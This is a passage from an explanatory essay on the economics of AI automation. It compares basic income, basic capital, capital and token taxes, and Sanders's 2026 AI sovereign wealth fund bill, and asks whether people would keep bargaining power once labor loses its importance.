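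### Cash payments and public shares

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Growiec and colleagues report that experiments have generally found little reduction in work and some improvement in well-being, but no country has adopted one permanently. Its effect on inequality depends largely on who pays for it. A basic income financed by taxing wages moves money among workers without taxing income from capital.

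Universal basic capital gives people shares instead of cash. Growiec and colleagues argue that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these shares, or ownership would concentrate again. Income from the shares grows with the capital stock, while a cash payment keeps up only if a legislature keeps raising it. In the large-growth case, a payment fixed at $20,000 falls from 20% of output per person to 2%, and owners have a reason to lobby against raising it.

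Growiec and colleagues compare these policies across their three stages of automation. In the first, people use AI as a tool, and in the second, machines do some but not all essential tasks on their own. In both stages, labor keeps a stable share of income in the long run, and redistribution supplements wages. In the third stage, full automation, nearly all income goes to physical capital, so who owns that capital and how it is taxed largely determine how income is distributed.

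The policies rank much the same at every stage. Universal basic capital reduces inequality in both ownership and income. A tax on capital that pays for a basic income can reduce income inequality just as well but leaves ownership concentrated. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed selling permits to build robots and compute and giving everyone the proceeds. Growiec and colleagues consider this equivalent to a capital tax but harder to evade, because companies pay before they build. They find that taxes on consumption, land and energy have weaker effects.

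Their lowest-ranked option is a token tax, which charges for the use of AI models. It could reduce inequality at first, but they expect AI software to become so abundant that its share of income falls to almost nothing. That depends on competition. If a few labs kept their strongest models scarce and expensive, software could keep earning large rents, and a tax on those rents would still raise money. Korinek and Lockwood would charge token taxes only when consumers use AI directly, because taxing business use discourages production.

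The two papers disagree less about consumption taxes than they seem to. Growiec and colleagues prefer capital taxes because capital is the most unequally owned source of income, but their framework doesn't estimate how much those taxes would reduce saving. Korinek and Lockwood focus on that reduction, and prefer consumption taxes as long as capital owners spend enough for the taxes to work.

### When capital can leave

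A country that taxes capital when others don't may lose it. Owners can build their next machines in another country without moving the ones they already have. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and reinvests all the returns in the one with lower taxes. Ignoring wear, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about eight years at a 5% return, or just over two years at 20%. AI chips wear out or go out of date quickly, which speeds up the shift.

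Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make factories easier to relocate, because without workers they could go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or space. Profits are even easier to move. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how a company can place its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its foreign subsidiaries for using it. If a subsidiary earns $100 million and pays $95 million for the right to use a model, the local government can tax only the remaining $5 million.

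Governments have forced tax havens to cooperate before. In 2010 the United States threatened a 30% tax on payments to foreign banks that hid American customers' accounts, and Trammell and Patel credit this with ending Swiss banking secrecy. They worry that such threats will stop working, because although a small tax haven can't resist the United States today, a country that attracted most of the world's robots might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. They hope AI will make international agreements easier to monitor and enforce, but call this hope tenuous.

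A government can also tax where the customers are, as consumption taxes already do, because customers are harder to move. Growiec and colleagues cite a proposal to base companies' contributions to a public capital fund on their sales in the country, so that a company couldn't avoid contributing by moving its headquarters or data centers. This approach helps a country with many customers more than a poor one that buys little AI.

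### The proposals of 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026, S. 4825) on June 18, 2026. Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

The bill would apply to companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI services, AI data centers, AI computing hardware or advanced robotics. Each would issue new shares until the government owned half the company. Companies with other businesses would first have to separate their AI business. According to the U.S. Senate text, a public fund would hold the shares. Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs, on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing.

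*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that the payout could start at more than $1,000 a year for everyone in America. To pay everyone $20,000 a year, the fund would have to be nearly 20 times as large. Even the first payments would need about $350 billion a year in cash. The bill says that payments must not require the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come mostly from dividends. If Nvidia earned $65 billion every quarter and paid it all out as dividends, the fund's half would be about $130 billion a year.

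The bill would also tax later share issues, although the press release calls the tax "one-time". Whenever a company issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the first transfer, and private owners hold half. It sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data center, which adds $10 billion to its value. The fund's half is now worth $55 billion and the new investors hold $10 billion, so the original private owners hold $45 billion, down from $50 billion. They break even only if the data center adds $20 billion. Under a cash-flow tax, the government would have paid half the cost. The bill would therefore push companies to borrow or reinvest profits instead of selling shares, and would make it harder for young companies without profits to grow.

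President Trump has also spoken in favor of public stakes. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) reports that Trump said in June he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", and promised that the public would become "very rich". The remarks Zuckerman reports did not specify the size of a stake or how to acquire it. Trump ordered plans for a general wealth fund in 2025, and his government has since taken stakes in companies such as the chipmaker Intel.

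AI companies have published policy proposals too, including OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* and the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Sanders's bill cites both companies as supporters of a public fund, quoting OpenAI's proposal to give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" and Anthropic's suggestion that a fund could distribute wealth from AI "more equitably". Neither quotation endorses giving up half of a company's shares. Zuckerman suspects that the companies see a fund partly as insurance against regulation and competition.

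The idea of a 50% public stake is popular. The polling company Verasight interviewed 1,690 American adults from June 18 to 29 and found that 69% supported requiring AI companies to transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund (*What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, 2026). Support was 82% among Democrats, 77% among independents and 59% among Republicans. When the question named Sanders, support fell to 64% overall and 48% among Republicans. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, cautions that a survey's wording can affect the result. As Verasight describes the question, it mentioned no cost, such as lower returns on respondents' own pensions.

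### Risk, control and conflicts of interest

A sovereign wealth fund usually invests a government's surplus revenue (Schena 2026). Norway's fund, built from oil revenue, holds more than $390,000 per citizen in thousands of companies around the world. The United States runs a deficit, so it would have to borrow to buy shares, and taxpayers would still owe the money if the shares fell. Sanders's bill would avoid that risk by taking the shares without paying for them. The fund would hold about $20,000 per American, all of it in AI and robotics businesses. If the shares lost half their value and didn't recover, the payments would also halve. Alaska's oil fund, which the bill cites as a model, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

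Critics also object to government control. Under the bill, the president would nominate a seven-member commission from lists supplied by congressional leaders. The commission would vote the fund's shares and choose directors, who could put worker welfare and public safety ahead of profit. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, argues that government involvement in boardrooms would slow innovation and deprive customers of new products. The Center Square quotes analysts who expect AI companies to move abroad. Existing data centers can't move, but founders could start the next company in another country. A transfer would do little to discourage later investment if people believed it would happen only once, but a government that has taken shares once will struggle to convince them that it won't do so again.

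A conflict of interest could arise even if the commission were honest and competent. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) objects that public ownership ties the public interest to the profits and share prices of AI companies. A government that owns half of every leading lab loses money when the labs undercut each other's prices, although buyers gain. It may also lose money when it delays a dangerous model. The bill forbids the commission to use its shareholder votes to coordinate competitors, but voters who receive a yearly check would still have a reason to oppose rules that reduce it. A fund that owned a small part of every industry, as Norway's does, would have a weaker conflict and less risk. A tax on AI profits would create some of the same conflict, since it also raises more money when the companies earn more.

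### Whether people could still demand a share

Redistribution looks economically manageable if countries cooperate, particularly after large growth. It is harder to say whether governments would keep sharing the gains once most people had no bargaining power. Carvalho argues that industrial countries built welfare states to prevent revolution, and that the rich have always needed other people as workers and soldiers. If AI and robots can do both jobs, he sees no reason for elites to support a basic income, and some reason for them to cut public education. He considers this worst case unlikely, but thinks it deserves attention because it would be so bad.

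Bargaining power could also shift to AI companies. Carvalho expects governments that lose income tax revenue to negotiate with the AI industry over new taxes, which would give the industry influence over government spending. If ten companies provided half of all tax revenue, any one of them would have a lot of leverage if it threatened to leave.

Trammell and Patel accept that industrial workers' importance to production may have helped spread democracy, but think democracy could survive the loss of that importance. They argue that people whose work nobody needs can still have power if they are able to do great damage, and that AI may give more people this ability. They hope societies will find a milder way to keep power widely shared, which they compare to people going to the gym after physical labor disappeared.

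The comparison shows that people can deliberately preserve what they once got as a by-product, but the argument that rulers would pay people out of fear of destructive attacks is weak. A commenter on the essay points out that biological weapons threaten people much more than a government that runs on machines. Rulers who feared such attacks would also have a reason to watch and restrict the population instead of paying it.

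Votes and law are a better basis for the reply. Most retired people produce nothing for the market, yet Carvalho himself doubts that any American government could survive ending Social Security, the public pension. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, adds that earlier economic upheavals led to the welfare state, the modern income tax and the value-added tax, sometimes after a delay. Both precedents come from societies that still needed most people. Pensioners vote alongside workers who expect to retire, and officials, police officers and soldiers carry out the law. The commenter's strongest point is that AI could replace these officials, police officers and soldiers too, so the state might stop depending on human cooperation at about the same time as employers do.

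After rapid growth, a basic payment would cost owners a small share of their income, which weakens the pessimistic case. Owners who could end poverty by giving up 2 or 3% of their income might do so out of sympathy or to avoid unrest, even if nobody could force them. But people living on such a payment would depend on the owners' goodwill. Shares with voting rights, or a legal claim on a public fund, would be harder to take away, provided that courts still enforced them. Korinek and Lockwood recommend preparing public funds and broader ownership of AI companies before labor loses its importance, while most people still have bargaining power from their work as well as their votes.
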